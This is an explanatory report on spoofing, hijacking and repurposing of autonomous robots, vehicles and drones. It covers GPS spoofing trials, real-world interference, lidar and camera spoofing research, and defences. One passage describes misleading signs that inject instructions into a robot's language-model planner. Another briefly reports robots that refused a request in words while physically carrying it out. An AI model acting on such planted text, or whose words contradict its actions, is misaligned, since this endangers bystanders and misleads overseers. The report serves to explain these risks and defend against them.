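# Hijacking, Spoofing and Repurposing of Autonomous Robots, Vehicles and Drones

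## How autonomous machines sense, decide and take orders

Autonomous robots, vehicles and drones measure their surroundings, decide what to do and move, with a person stepping in only some of the time. They include delivery robots, self-driving cars, robot vacuum cleaners, four-legged inspection robots and camera drones. They differ widely in how much they do unaided, and many still have a human supervisor connected over a network. Because they have mass and motors, a false reading or a forged command can lead to a collision or an injury as well as to lost data.

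People use autonomous machines to cause harm in three main ways. Spoofing is feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. Takeover, or hijacking, is gaining command of a machine without its owner's permission. Repurposing is using a machine one already possesses, lawfully or not, for a harmful purpose its maker did not intend. Jamming, which often accompanies spoofing, covers a signal with noise so that the receiver gets nothing usable.

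### The control loop

Nearly every autonomous machine runs the same loop. Sensors take readings, and software combines them to estimate where the machine is, what is around it and where moving objects are heading. A planning program then picks a route and a next movement, which motors and brakes carry out. The movement changes what the sensors measure, and the loop repeats, usually many times a second.

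Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the American company's annual report for 2025, describes a fleet of more than 2,000 sidewalk delivery robots. In the morning, a robot leaves its depot. When a customer orders dinner through Uber Eats or DoorDash, the platform sends the robot a delivery request, and the robot drives to the restaurant and waits outside until the staff load the food. It then drives to the customer, who unlocks the cargo bin with an app or by entering a code on the touch screen. At night, the robot returns to the depot for charging, repairs and upgrades.

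When a delivery robot reaches a street crossing, it scans the area with laser sensors, ultrasonic sensors and cameras. Onboard AI models use the readings to identify the sidewalk surface, intersection, traffic signal, pedestrians and cars, and to predict where moving pedestrians and cars will go. The robot then waits, crosses or steers around an obstacle, taking new readings as it does so. A remote supervisor watching by video over the mobile network may help it cross. In some environments the robot drives unsupervised, which lets one supervisor look after several deliveries at once.

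*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, argues that this loop through the physical world separates a robot from ordinary software. The machine's own motion can amplify an error in perception, planning or control before anything corrects it. The delivery robot has a top speed of 18 kilometres per hour, or five metres per second, so if its software loses track of a pedestrian for one second, the robot may be five metres closer to them when the software finds them again.

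Serve Robotics has put two safeguards near the end of the loop. Automatic braking overrides a supervisor's command if it would cause a collision, and a mechanical brake stops the robot if the power, electronics or computer fails. The company presents the override as protection against a supervisor's mistake. It should also stop some hostile commands, since it works the same way whatever the reason for the command. But automatic braking relies on the sensors, so an attacker who spoofs them might prevent a necessary stop or cause a needless one.

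### What the sensors measure

Satellite navigation systems such as GPS and Galileo find a position from the timing of satellite signals. Cameras capture colour, texture and writing, which the other sensors largely miss. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and builds up a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It gives less detail than lidar but works better in rain and fog, and it can measure how fast an object is approaching. Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which lets a machine track its own movement between position fixes, though small errors accumulate.

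Most machines carry several of these. *Who we are*, a question-and-answer page from Starship, another operator, describes delivery robots that have twelve cameras, ultrasonic sensors and radar, and combine GPS with computer vision to find their position. Using several kinds of sensor helps cover the weaknesses of each. It can also make spoofing harder, because a false satellite position may disagree with what the cameras show. This only works if the software compares the sources, rather than using each for a separate function, and responds sensibly when they conflict.

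All of these sensors infer something about their surroundings from a physical signal, so someone who can produce a similar signal may be able to cause a false reading. Feng and colleagues list attacks that use light, lasers and sound. They point out that an attacker's laser pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same failure, which makes it hard to tell an attack from an accident afterwards.

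### How orders arrive

Orders reach a machine by several routes, often on the same day.

- **Radio link.** A handheld controller sends commands straight to the machine, as with most small drones.
- **Local wireless.** A phone connects over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, commonly when the owner first sets the machine up.
- **The maker's server.** An app or a supervisor sends a command over the internet to a company's computers, which relay it to the machine.
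- **Software update.** The maker replaces part of the program itself, and with it the rules for handling every other order.
- **Spoken or written instruction.** A person tells the machine what to do in ordinary language, and a model interprets the request.

Another path to the motors runs through middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's sensors, planner and motors. Feng and colleagues trace how an intruder who can insert messages into the middleware may command the motors while bypassing the planner, in which case a careful planner offers no protection.

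Authentication establishes who is sending a command, and authorisation establishes whether that sender may command the machine. For example, a customer's app should be able to unlock the bin of the robot carrying their order, but not steer that robot or open another robot's bin. If a server checked only that the customer had a valid account, any customer could command any robot in the fleet.

Makers often build remote control into autonomous machines. Starship's robots at the University of New Mexico drive themselves most of the time, but a human can take control remotely at any moment, according to CampusDish, the campus dining site. This lets an operator rescue a robot stuck at a kerb, but it also means the robot's safety depends on preventing unauthorised people from using the same controls.

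### Where an attacker enters the loop

Spoofing acts on the sensing step, so it can cause a dangerous movement even when the rest of the software works as designed. For example, a false laser return becomes an obstacle in the estimate, the planner responds, and the vehicle brakes hard on an empty road. The attacker doesn't need a password or a flaw in the program, but usually has to be nearby because the false signal must reach the sensor. Spoofing a camera or lidar generally requires a clear line of sight, while a radio signal can carry further.

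Attackers can take over a machine through the routes that carry its orders, and each route requires different access. Security specialists score software flaws partly by where the attacker must be. *Adjacent Attacker* (2024), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, lists four levels. A "network" flaw can be attacked from anywhere on the internet. An "adjacent" flaw requires access to the same local network, a "local" flaw requires access to the system itself or a user whom the attacker can trick, and a "physical" flaw requires physical access to the device. A weakness in Bluetooth set-up therefore exposes machines within wireless range of the attacker. A weakness in a maker's server may expose the whole fleet, sometimes to anyone with an ordinary customer account. Tampering with an update requires access to the systems that build or distribute the software, which is harder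 to get, but the harm may appear long afterwards and far away.

A repurposed machine still senses, decides and takes orders as designed. Its sensor readings are correct, and its commands are authentic, given by the owner or by a thief with the owner's controller. The attacker may need only enough money to buy a machine. Encryption and passwords do not help, because they are designed to ensure that the machine obeys its legitimate operator. Safeguards must instead come from limits that the maker builds into the product, restrictions on sale, or people who can detect and stop the machine from outside.

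### What foundation models change

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. In robots, it usually takes over one or more parts of the loop. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use such models, divides the work into modules. Perception turns the surroundings into observations, planning breaks a goal into steps, a "policy" turns the current step into an action, and control software converts the action into motor commands the hardware can execute.

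The planner is typically a language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images. Asked to clear a table, it might produce a list: go to the table, pick up the cup, carry it to the sink. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that such models often write their output in a fixed format that ordinary control software can act on. This makes the written output part of the command path. A filter that checks only for offensive language will miss a polite, correctly formatted instruction to drive forward when somebody is standing in the way.

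The planner can also be attacked through its input. Reading helps a robot find the right door and heed a notice that the sidewalk is closed. But the model receives the notice, the rest of the scene and the owner's request together, and nothing in its design reliably marks which words carry authority, so it may treat any writing in view as relevant to its decision. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, misleading signs redirected a robot's planner. The attacker did not need access to the model's internals, but the effect depended on the sign's visibility, its placement and the camera's angle.

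The words on such a sign work as an order, but the sign does not fit neatly under spoofing or takeover. The camera accurately records a real object, and nobody has broken into a command channel. Authentication on the radio link or the server cannot detect the order, because it never passes through either.

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In the scheme of Gong and colleagues, it spans both planning and policy. With separate modules, an engineer investigating a near miss can check whether perception found the pedestrian, whether the plan left enough room and whether the controller followed the plan. A model that merges these steps may produce no list of objects or written plan to examine. Some of these models do write out a plan before acting, which gives the engineer something to examine but also gives an attacker something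 else to corrupt.

Engineers can still check a movement after the model proposes it. Feng and colleagues recommend testing each proposed action against physical limits and adding hardware that blocks unsafe commands, much as the delivery robot's brake overrides its supervisor. These checks are suited to preventing collisions and excessive force, but they do much less to stop a robot from driving safely to the wrong address or filming a room it shouldn't.

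### Grades of evidence

Claims about attacks on autonomous machines rest on three grades of evidence. Laboratory results come from simulation or research equipment and can show that an attack mechanism works. Product demonstrations are tests on machines that are on sale, usually run by security researchers with the owner's consent, and can show that the mechanism works on something people buy. Malicious incidents are cases of deliberate real-world misuse, and only they can show that someone has used the mechanism to do harm.

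MITRE, an American non-profit, uses a similar scale in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" once it has worked in research, "demonstrated" once it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" once an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by these levels. However, the labels apply to a technique across all AI systems, so one that criminals have used against an office chatbot counts as "realized" even if nobody has tried it on a robot.

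Much of the public evidence about robots consists of CVEs, numbered public records that each describe a security flaw in a product. A CVE establishes that someone found and reported a flaw, and a machine may have many entries simply because researchers examined it closely. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers have exploited. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Failed attempts also count, but scanning, security research and proof-of-concept code do not. The agency notes that public attack code does not by itself mean that anyone has used the flaw or will.

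The gap between the two lists is large. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive behind its list, attackers have used less than 4% of known flaws. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, from the security firm VulnCheck, counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 1.4 for every hundred recorded, down from 1.9 a year earlier. Both figures cover software of every kind, so neither gives a rate for robots. A short list of robot incidents doesn't prove that attacks are rare, either. Gong and colleagues warn that the logs and update histories investigators need may be incomplete or out of reach. An attack that looks like a malfunction may also never be counted.

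Laboratory papers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attacker succeeded. The rate depends on what counts as success. Suppose that in 100 trials a planner writes a harmful plan 90 times, the robot begins to carry it out 60 times, and it completes the harmful act 20 times. The success rate is 90% if writing the plan counts, 60% if the robot must begin the act, and 20% if it must complete it. Some robots have also refused a request in words while physically carrying it out, so the rate measured from actions can be higher than the rate measured from words. Gong and colleagues found so little agreement on tests and measures that they used labels such as "high" and "medium" where they could not compare the numbers.

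Even a success rate based on completed physical harm doesn't measure how often anyone attempts an attack. The expected number of successful attacks is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Laboratory tests measure only that chance, under conditions the researchers chose. Some of these conditions favor the attacker, such as full access to the model's internal workings or control over its training. A method that succeeds 1% of the time could cause about a hundred incidents if someone automates it and tries it on ten thousand machines, which is more than a method that succeeds in 95% of trials would cause if nobody used it.

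## False satellite signals sent to ships and drones

People interfere with satellite navigation every day, mostly in and around war zones, so the evidence on these attacks includes field reports as well as experiments. Most of the reports concern ships and airliners with crews aboard. They are also relevant to autonomous craft, which often carry the same kind of receiver and have no crew aboard to check their position by eye.

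### How a receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its position in orbit. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the receiver can calculate its distance from the satellite using the time the signal takes to arrive. A signal from a satellite 20,000 kilometres away takes about 67 thousandths of a second.

The satellites carry atomic clocks, but an ordinary receiver has a cheap quartz clock that is always slightly wrong. Engineers call the distance it measures a pseudorange, because the clock's error is mixed into it:

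ρ = r + c × b

Here ρ is the measured range, r is the true distance to the satellite, c is the speed of light and b is how far the receiver's clock runs ahead. The full equation also has small terms for atmospheric delays and noise. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a clock that is one microsecond ahead makes a satellite 20,000 kilometres away appear to be 20,000.3 kilometres away.

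The receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and b, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. The clock error adds the same 300 metres to every range, so the receiver can solve for it and remove it. An extra delay on only one signal does not cancel. If the receiver is using only four satellites, an extra microsecond of delay on one signal can move the computed position by hundreds of metres.

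A spoofer imitates the whole set of satellite signals, with delays that match a false location. The false distances to the satellites agree with one another, so the receiver computes a normal-looking position.

### Why civil signals can be imitated

Public documents describe civil satellite signals in full, which lets manufacturers worldwide build receivers but also helps forgers. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, point out that civil signals are unencrypted and carry no proof of origin, and that most of the data in them is predictable. Military GPS signals are much harder to imitate because they are unpredictable to anyone without the key.

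A cybersecurity researcher at Georgia Tech explains that satellite signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them.

Jamming and spoofing both exploit that weakness. When a receiver is jammed, the crew or the autopilot can detect that it has stopped working and switch to another method of navigation. A spoofed receiver, however, keeps reporting positions, and its display may look normal.

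Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, judged that building a sophisticated spoofer was orders of magnitude harder than building a jammer, and estimated that somewhat more than a hundred university researchers could do it from scratch within a year. They also warned that cruder equipment could still confuse a drone. Spoofing has since become easier. *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Lab at the University of Texas at Austin, describes both jamming and spoofing of the original civil GPS signal as simple with tools that are now freely available.

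### The Texas trials of 2012 and 2013

The best-documented demonstrations of spoofing against moving craft come from the same group. On 19 June 2012 it tested a spoofer on a flying drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The university owned the drone, which was about 1.5 metres long and of a type that police forces used. The university flew it unmodified, with a safety pilot standing by.

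The drone hovered about 18 metres above the ground while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop some 600 metres away. Once the drone's receiver was following the false signals, the researchers made it report that the drone was drifting when it was not. The flight controller corrected by moving the drone the opposite way, so a false report of a climb made the drone drop.

The drone dropped even though it measured its height with an altimeter. Its software also used the vertical speed reported by GPS to predict the next height, and this was enough for false signals to force the drone downward in three demonstrations. The drone also carried motion sensors and a magnetometer, but its software blended their readings with the satellite position to improve its estimate and did not use them to reject a false position.

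UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) presents the result as proof that an outsider can commandeer a drone's GPS signals. The control was short-lived, however. Shepard and colleagues explain that the spoofer's operator has to replace the drone's own estimate of its position, which requires knowing its true position to within metres at every moment, and must also anticipate how the autopilot will react. They concluded that steering a drone precisely is difficult, though making it crash is not. The trial's target was easier because it was hovering at a known spot on a test range, so the trial provides little evidence about whether an attacker could divert a drone in mid-journey to a chosen place.

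A year later the group was invited aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. The captain gave full consent, according to the Radionavigation Lab, and the test took place in international waters about 30 miles off Italy. Two graduate students on the upper deck directed false signals at the yacht's GPS antennas.

The false signals made the yacht appear to drift slowly sideways, as if in an ocean current. The captain steered to correct the apparent drift and kept the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned line. Each correction took the yacht further from that line, until it was sailing a parallel track about 700 metres away. No alarm sounded, and UT Austin reports that the yacht's receivers could not distinguish the false signals from real ones.

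The trial showed that the yacht's standard equipment gave no warning, but the conditions favoured the researchers. Their transmitter was on the yacht itself, close to the antennas, and a separate shielded antenna gave them the yacht's true position throughout. The captain knew about the test and had agreed a safe route in advance. The trial therefore did not show whether someone on another vessel could do the same unnoticed, or how long an unwarned crew near a coast would take to see that landmarks did not match their displayed position.

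### Iran's claim of 2011

The drone trial followed a real incident that remains disputed. In December 2011, Iran captured a US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) surveillance drone with only minor damage. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, causing it to head home on autopilot. According to the engineer, Iran then fed it false GPS coordinates so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan.

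Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable". The drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are very hard to spoof. Some experts speculated that it might have switched to civil signals when the military ones were jammed, but that depends on how its makers had programmed it. When *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* was published by WNCG, a research centre at the same university, neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained how the drone came down intact. The drone was certainly captured, and spoofing is one possible explanation, but so far the only person known to have vouched for it spoke for the side that gained from the story.

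### Interference with ships

When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote up the yacht trial, they knew of no confirmed malicious spoofing attack. Reports of interference are now routine. The largest recent cluster comes from around the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran's war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026.

The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant ships in the region on security, reported more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation in the 24 hours before its advisory of 10 March. This total combined ships' reports with open-source monitoring, according to *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026). On 19 March, JMIC (2026) described ships that appeared to cross land, jump suddenly or move at impossible speeds, but judged that the interference had already peaked. By 9 April, JMIC was calling it sporadic and localised.

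UKMTO, the British navy's reporting service for merchant shipping, takes a similar view. Its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), dated 7 August, puts reports of interference below their March level and suggests that physical attacks were the greater concern, with 16 projectile strikes on ships since 6 July. Some of the decline in reports may only reflect low traffic through the strait, which was still about 90% below normal. JMIC found interference still recurring in late September. In November, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that it was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

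Official advisories from 2025 describe the same problem without giving totals. One from May, reproduced by the insurer Steamship Mutual, reported several hours of interference near Hormuz and assessed that it was unconnected to the interference in the Red Sea. In October, JMIC (2025) recorded a significant increase over a few days in reports from ships using GPS, Galileo and the Russian system GLONASS.

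The commercial tracker Windward counted an average of 970 ships a day affected by GPS interference around Hormuz in mid-June 2025, according to Port Technology's *GPS jamming disrupts hundreds of vessels in Strait of Hormuz*. Lloyd's List counted 3,719 incidents involving 2,694 vessels in the first eight days of the 2026 war.

These figures can't be combined into a single trend because some count ships and others count events, and one ship can produce several events in a day. News reports also tend to use "jamming" for both jamming and spoofing. Most of the data comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position to one another, so a ship that switches off its transmitter disappears from the count. Researchers who search these broadcasts for spoofing are cautious about their findings. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a public tool that maps suspicious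 tracks, labels even its filtered results "potential" spoofing events.

A false signal received by one ship also affects other vessels through AIS. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, Humphreys said that an experienced crew will soon realise something is wrong when the screen shows their ship circling on dry land, and can fall back on binoculars and radar. But the ship's AIS transmitter takes its position from the same receiver, so it broadcasts the false position to other vessels. An uncrewed boat that relied on AIS to avoid collisions could steer around a ship that isn't there, even if its own receiver was working.

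### Interference with aircraft

Aviation figures show the same rise over a longer period. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the association of air traffic control providers, dates the increase to August 2023. It cites an industry working group that estimated about 300 incidents of jamming and spoofing a day worldwide in January 2024 and more than 3,000 a day in August 2024. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that reports of jamming rose by 67% and reports of spoofing by 193% between 2023 and 2025.

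More recent growth looks slower. IATA's *Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) found that losses of GPS signal per thousand flights rose only slightly between 2024 and 2025, though some reports for 2025 had not yet arrived. All of these figures come from the industry, not a regulator, and depend partly on how diligently pilots file reports.

Airlines have so far coped with false satellite signals. IATA recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, and the most common types were tail strikes, landing-gear failures, runway excursions and damage on the ground. Airliners have other means of navigation and two trained pilots, both of which a small drone may lack, and IATA credits this redundancy with keeping flights safe.

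CANSO states that nobody is targeting civil aircraft directly and that they pick up interference when they fly over or near conflict zones. It is often unclear who is responsible. Interference disrupted Dutch aviation on 9 November 2026. *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026), published by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS, attributed it to a Russian warship. The word "likely" in the headline is appropriate because the attribution is based on a map of the ship's likely position.

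### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off the Saudi port of Jeddah, on 10 May 2025. JCtrans' *MSC Container Ship Crosses Bab el-Mandeb for First Time in 18 Months* (2025), citing Lloyd's List, reports that the ship lost 46 containers and another 305 were damaged. If spoofing caused the grounding, it is one of the clearest cases of physical damage from a false satellite signal.

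Three commercial analysts reached the same or a similar conclusion. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reported that Windward named spoofing as the likely cause within three days. Lloyd's List Intelligence noted large jumps in the ship's AIS track, including a position some 80 kilometres inland, according to *Spoofing grounding* (Maritime Risk International, 2025). A captain at Pole Star Global, another tracking firm, concluded that fake signals had given the crew a wrong position. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) calls this "jamming", although fake signals are spoofing.

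None of the three was conducting an official accident investigation, and the shipping company had not confirmed the cause when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. The AIS track is good evidence that something disturbed the ship's receiver, but it doesn't record what the officers on the bridge were looking at, whether they had noticed the fault, or what they were steering by when the ship ran aground. A position 80 kilometres inland should have made them distrust the display. An error of a few hundred metres would have been more dangerous, and much harder to see in the AIS data afterwards. An investigator would need the voyage recorder and the crew's testimony to settle these questions, so the grounding is best classed as a suspected malicious incident.

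### Drones in the war in Ukraine

The crew of the *MSC Antonia* could in principle have overruled the satellite position, but many of the long-range attack drones in the war in Ukraine have no pilot, even a remote one. They fly a stored route to fixed coordinates and use satellite navigation to correct their motion sensors, so a false position can directly change their course. Both sides use jamming and spoofing to defend against them, and Ukraine's air force has repeatedly reported Russian drones that lost their way under electronic interference, including some that flew into Belarus.

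This comes closest to routine hostile spoofing of autonomous craft, but the public evidence for individual cases is thin. The reports come from armed forces describing their own success. A drone that strays may have been spoofed or jammed, or may have malfunctioned, and its flight path alone often won't show which. The reports also fit the Texas researchers' finding that throwing a drone off course is much easier than guiding it to a chosen place. Defenders may have little control over where a drone comes down after it misses its target.

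### Checking the position against other sensors

The simplest defence is to compare the satellite position with something the attacker doesn't control. Sailors have long done this by dead reckoning, working out the ship's present position from its last known one using only heading and speed. If the satellite position moves away from the dead-reckoned one, either a current is pushing the ship or the signal is false.

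Bhatti and Humphreys turned this into a statistical test and ran it on the yacht's recorded data after the trial. At each check, software predicts the position from compass and speed and subtracts it from the satellite position. The difference, a two-dimensional vector ν, is then compared with how much it normally varies, which the matrix S describes:

q = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

The alarm sounds when q exceeds a threshold, which depends on how many false alarms the crew will tolerate. In one worked example, the crew tolerates one false alarm a month.

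The interval between checks also matters. If it is too short, the false drift between checks is too small to distinguish from the effect of a real current, and if it is too long, the ship may already be in danger by the next check. The researchers calculated that the best interval for the yacht was about 250 seconds. Even at that interval, the slowest and hardest-to-detect attacks had roughly a 90% chance of taking the yacht more than 200 metres off course before any alarm.

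The recorded data supported this. The researchers ran the test with five different starting times. The test missed the slow first stage of the attack in all five runs, but in four of them it caught the faster second stage before the yacht was 700 metres off course. The yacht's speed log was not working, so the researchers had to assume a constant speed, which may have affected the result somewhat.

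The check protects a ship on the open sea much better than one entering a harbour, where a small error can put it on the rocks. The calculated chance of missing a worst-case attack falls to about two-thirds if the ship can safely stray 3 kilometres, and close to zero if it can stray 7 kilometres.

A drone can use motion sensors for dead reckoning, but their errors accumulate, so it has the same weakness to slow drift. The 2012 trial showed that carrying these sensors is not enough. When their estimate conflicts with the satellite position, the software has to discard the satellite position rather than average the two.

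Checks against the surroundings don't drift this way. JMIC advises crews to compare the satellite position with radar distances to known objects, visual bearings and water depth. An autonomous craft can match camera images or radar echoes to a stored map. Bhatti and Humphreys thought that full use of radar would improve security significantly, but found that radar images often line up poorly with charts even in normal conditions. Many crews therefore don't attempt the comparison or don't trust it. Low-frequency radar can also detect the shore only from within about 20 kilometres. Cameras need light and clear air, and open water has no landmarks to match.

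### Using several antennas

Another defence checks the directions the signals come from instead of the position they give. Real satellites are spread across the sky, whereas a spoofer usually sends all its fake signals from a single antenna. A receiver with two antennas a short distance apart can measure the small difference in each signal's arrival at the two. This difference depends on the signal's direction, so it varies among real satellites but is the same for every signal from a lone spoofer's antenna.

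The two-antenna method should catch the slow drift that defeated the yacht's cross-check, because the signals' direction reveals the spoofer however slowly the false position moves. Bhatti and Humphreys considered the method especially promising for ships, which have the space and budget for it. They were less hopeful about small drones, where added size and cost matter more, and expected any such technique to take years to come into wide use. The yacht trial tested only dead reckoning, so it doesn't show how often the two-antenna method would succeed.

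An attacker transmitting from several places would be harder to detect with this method. The antennas can reveal that a signal is false, but they don't by themselves supply the true position, so the craft still needs another way to navigate. Plain jamming makes two ordinary antennas lose the satellites just as it does one.

### Signing the signals

A satellite can also prove that it sent a message by attaching a digital signature that a forger can't produce. Shepard and colleagues called for such signatures on civil GPS in 2012, when the proposals had no dedicated funding. The European Union's Galileo system began regular service of a version called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication in July 2025. Each satellite attaches a short code computed with a secret key and publishes the key a little later. The receiver stores the message and code, then uses the key to check that they match.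 By the time the key is public, it is too late to forge a message with it, as long as the receiver's clock is roughly right.

The scheme authenticates the content of the message, which gives the satellite's orbit and the time on its clock. A signature on the content cannot authenticate the message's arrival time, which the receiver also uses to calculate its position. An attacker can therefore rebroadcast recorded genuine signals with valid signatures but false delays, leaving the signed part of the equation above intact but making ρ wrong. Two antennas may detect a rebroadcast from a single transmitter, which is one reason to use both methods together. Signing the ranging code itself, which the receiver uses to measure arrival time, would make rebroadcasting harder, and Shepard and colleagues preferred that option for GPS.

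Receivers also cannot verify a message immediately. Under the GPS proposals of 2012, they would have checked each satellite once every five minutes, a delay that might be acceptable for a ship but too long for a drone near the ground.

No kind of signature protects against jamming, because the receiver gets no message to check. This may matter more as attackers change their methods. In an analysis covered by heise online's *Study*, Polish researchers working for the security firm Hensec found that interference near the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad had shifted from spoofing towards jamming.

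The most immediate obstacle is old equipment. Humphreys said in March 2026 that many ships, and every GPS receiver built into an aircraft flying today, receive only the original civil GPS signal. Such receivers can't read Galileo's signatures, so owners would have to replace them, and aviation equipment in particular changes slowly.

### What happens after an alarm

Detecting a false signal is of little use if the craft has no other way to navigate. Shepard and colleagues proposed that US regulators require spoof-resistant navigation on non-recreational civil drones heavier than 18 pounds (about 8 kilograms). A drone would pass if it withstood or detected each of four standard attacks in the laboratory. They wanted drones that detect spoofing to also have a mode for flying without GPS.

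When a navigation system switches to dead reckoning, the change needs to be obvious to whoever is in charge. In June 1995 the GPS antenna cable of the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, and neither the crew nor the autopilot detected the change. According to Bhatti and Humphreys, the officers explained away one buoy and ignored the absence of another, and the error had grown to 31 kilometres when the ship ran aground off Nantucket. Manufacturers afterwards made bridge systems show a lost signal more clearly, and a second GPS unit became standard. Spoofing would defeat both improvements, because the signal never appears to be lost and the second unit receives the same false signal.

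## False objects and road signs shown to self-driving cars

A false satellite position can take a vehicle off its route, but a self-driving car avoids the vehicle in front by using lidar, cameras and radar, which observe the road directly. Researchers have fooled these sensors too, first in laboratories and more recently on moving vehicles. Almost all the evidence on false objects and signs comes from researchers' tests, unlike the evidence on satellite spoofing.

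### How a lidar can measure the wrong distance

A lidar's laser pulse travels to an object and back, so the distance is

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between firing and echo. An echo after 200 billionths of a second means that the object is 30 metres away. The lidar repeats this in thousands of directions about ten times a second, and a program called a detector searches the resulting points for shapes such as cars and pedestrians.

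If a strong pulse from another laser reaches the lidar 100 billionths of a second after it fires its own, the lidar may record a point at 15 metres instead of at the true distance. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, explain that a car has trouble recognising this because the false pulse comes in by the same route as a real echo, and the attacker never touches the sensor or interferes with its data.

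The attacker can change a point's distance but not its direction, because the lidar calculates direction from its own aim. To create a false car, the attacker needs many points at distances that form a car's surface, which requires predicting when the lidar will fire each pulse. Hiding a real car takes less precision. The false pulses only have to overpower the genuine echoes. This scatters the car's points to wrong distances, so the detector no longer finds a car-shaped group.

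### How a sign can mislead a camera

A single camera doesn't measure distance, so a picture of a pedestrian projected onto a flat surface can look like a real one. The image is usually interpreted by a neural network, which has learned from examples to recognise patterns in the pixels. These patterns sometimes differ from the features a person would use, so researchers can design a sticker that stops the network from detecting a stop sign, although any driver would still recognise it. They can also design a poster that the network mistakes for a sign.

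Light alone can also make a network misread a sign. A newsletter by Laskov (2026), *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, mentions an example from a recent survey in which a flashlight caused a 30 km/h sign to be classified as 80 km/h. In all these cases the network misidentifies what is in the image, whereas a robot guided by a language model may read a sign correctly and then follow its instructions.

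A sticker computed to fool one neural network may not fool another. It must also work from many distances and angles, and in changing light, as the car approaches.

### From one lidar to nine

Researchers first showed in 2015 that they could create false lidar points by sending a lidar's own pulses back to it. Those points could only appear farther away than the attacker's equipment. By 2019 researchers could place points closer than the equipment, but only a few dozen, whereas a car just ahead normally produces about 2,000. Cao and colleagues made up for the shortage by searching for small groups of points that a neural network would mistake for a vehicle. *Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes their two simulated case studies, one in which the attack made a car brake and one in which it kept a car from moving off.

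For several years, researchers tested their attacks almost entirely on one lidar, the VLP-16, an early spinning model. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested attacks on nine lidars, old and new, and found that several common assumptions were wrong.

One assumption was that an attacker could create only a few false points and so had to exploit a weakness in the neural network. With better equipment, the researchers made the VLP-16 lidar register more than 6,000 false points from up to 10 metres away, enough to form the shape of a complete car. This also undermined some proposed defences that relied on false objects being crude.

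Another assumption, that attackers could draw any shape they chose, held for only one of the seven lidars on which the researchers measured false points, the VLP-16. Another older model fires two lasers at once, so its false points came in pairs at the same distance. The newer models vary the timing of their pulses or send them in a coded pattern. Manufacturers added these features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another.

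These features made it very hard for attackers to make a chosen shape appear, but attackers could still hide objects from most of the newer lidars. Researchers had expected the features to largely prevent spoofing. In an outdoor test, false pulses made a detector miss five real cars for more than ten seconds.

The researchers then put the measured effects into a driving simulator. A simulated car running Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, approached another car at 40 km/h. The team ran ten trials for each lidar and each distance at which the attack began. With the three lidars that lacked pulse coding, the car crashed in every trial when the attack began at 18 metres or more. When it began at 10 metres, the car crashed in at most one trial in ten, presumably because it had already started to brake. One of those three lidars randomises its timing, so that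 feature alone did not prevent the crashes. The car never crashed with a pulse-coded lidar.

### Trials on moving vehicles

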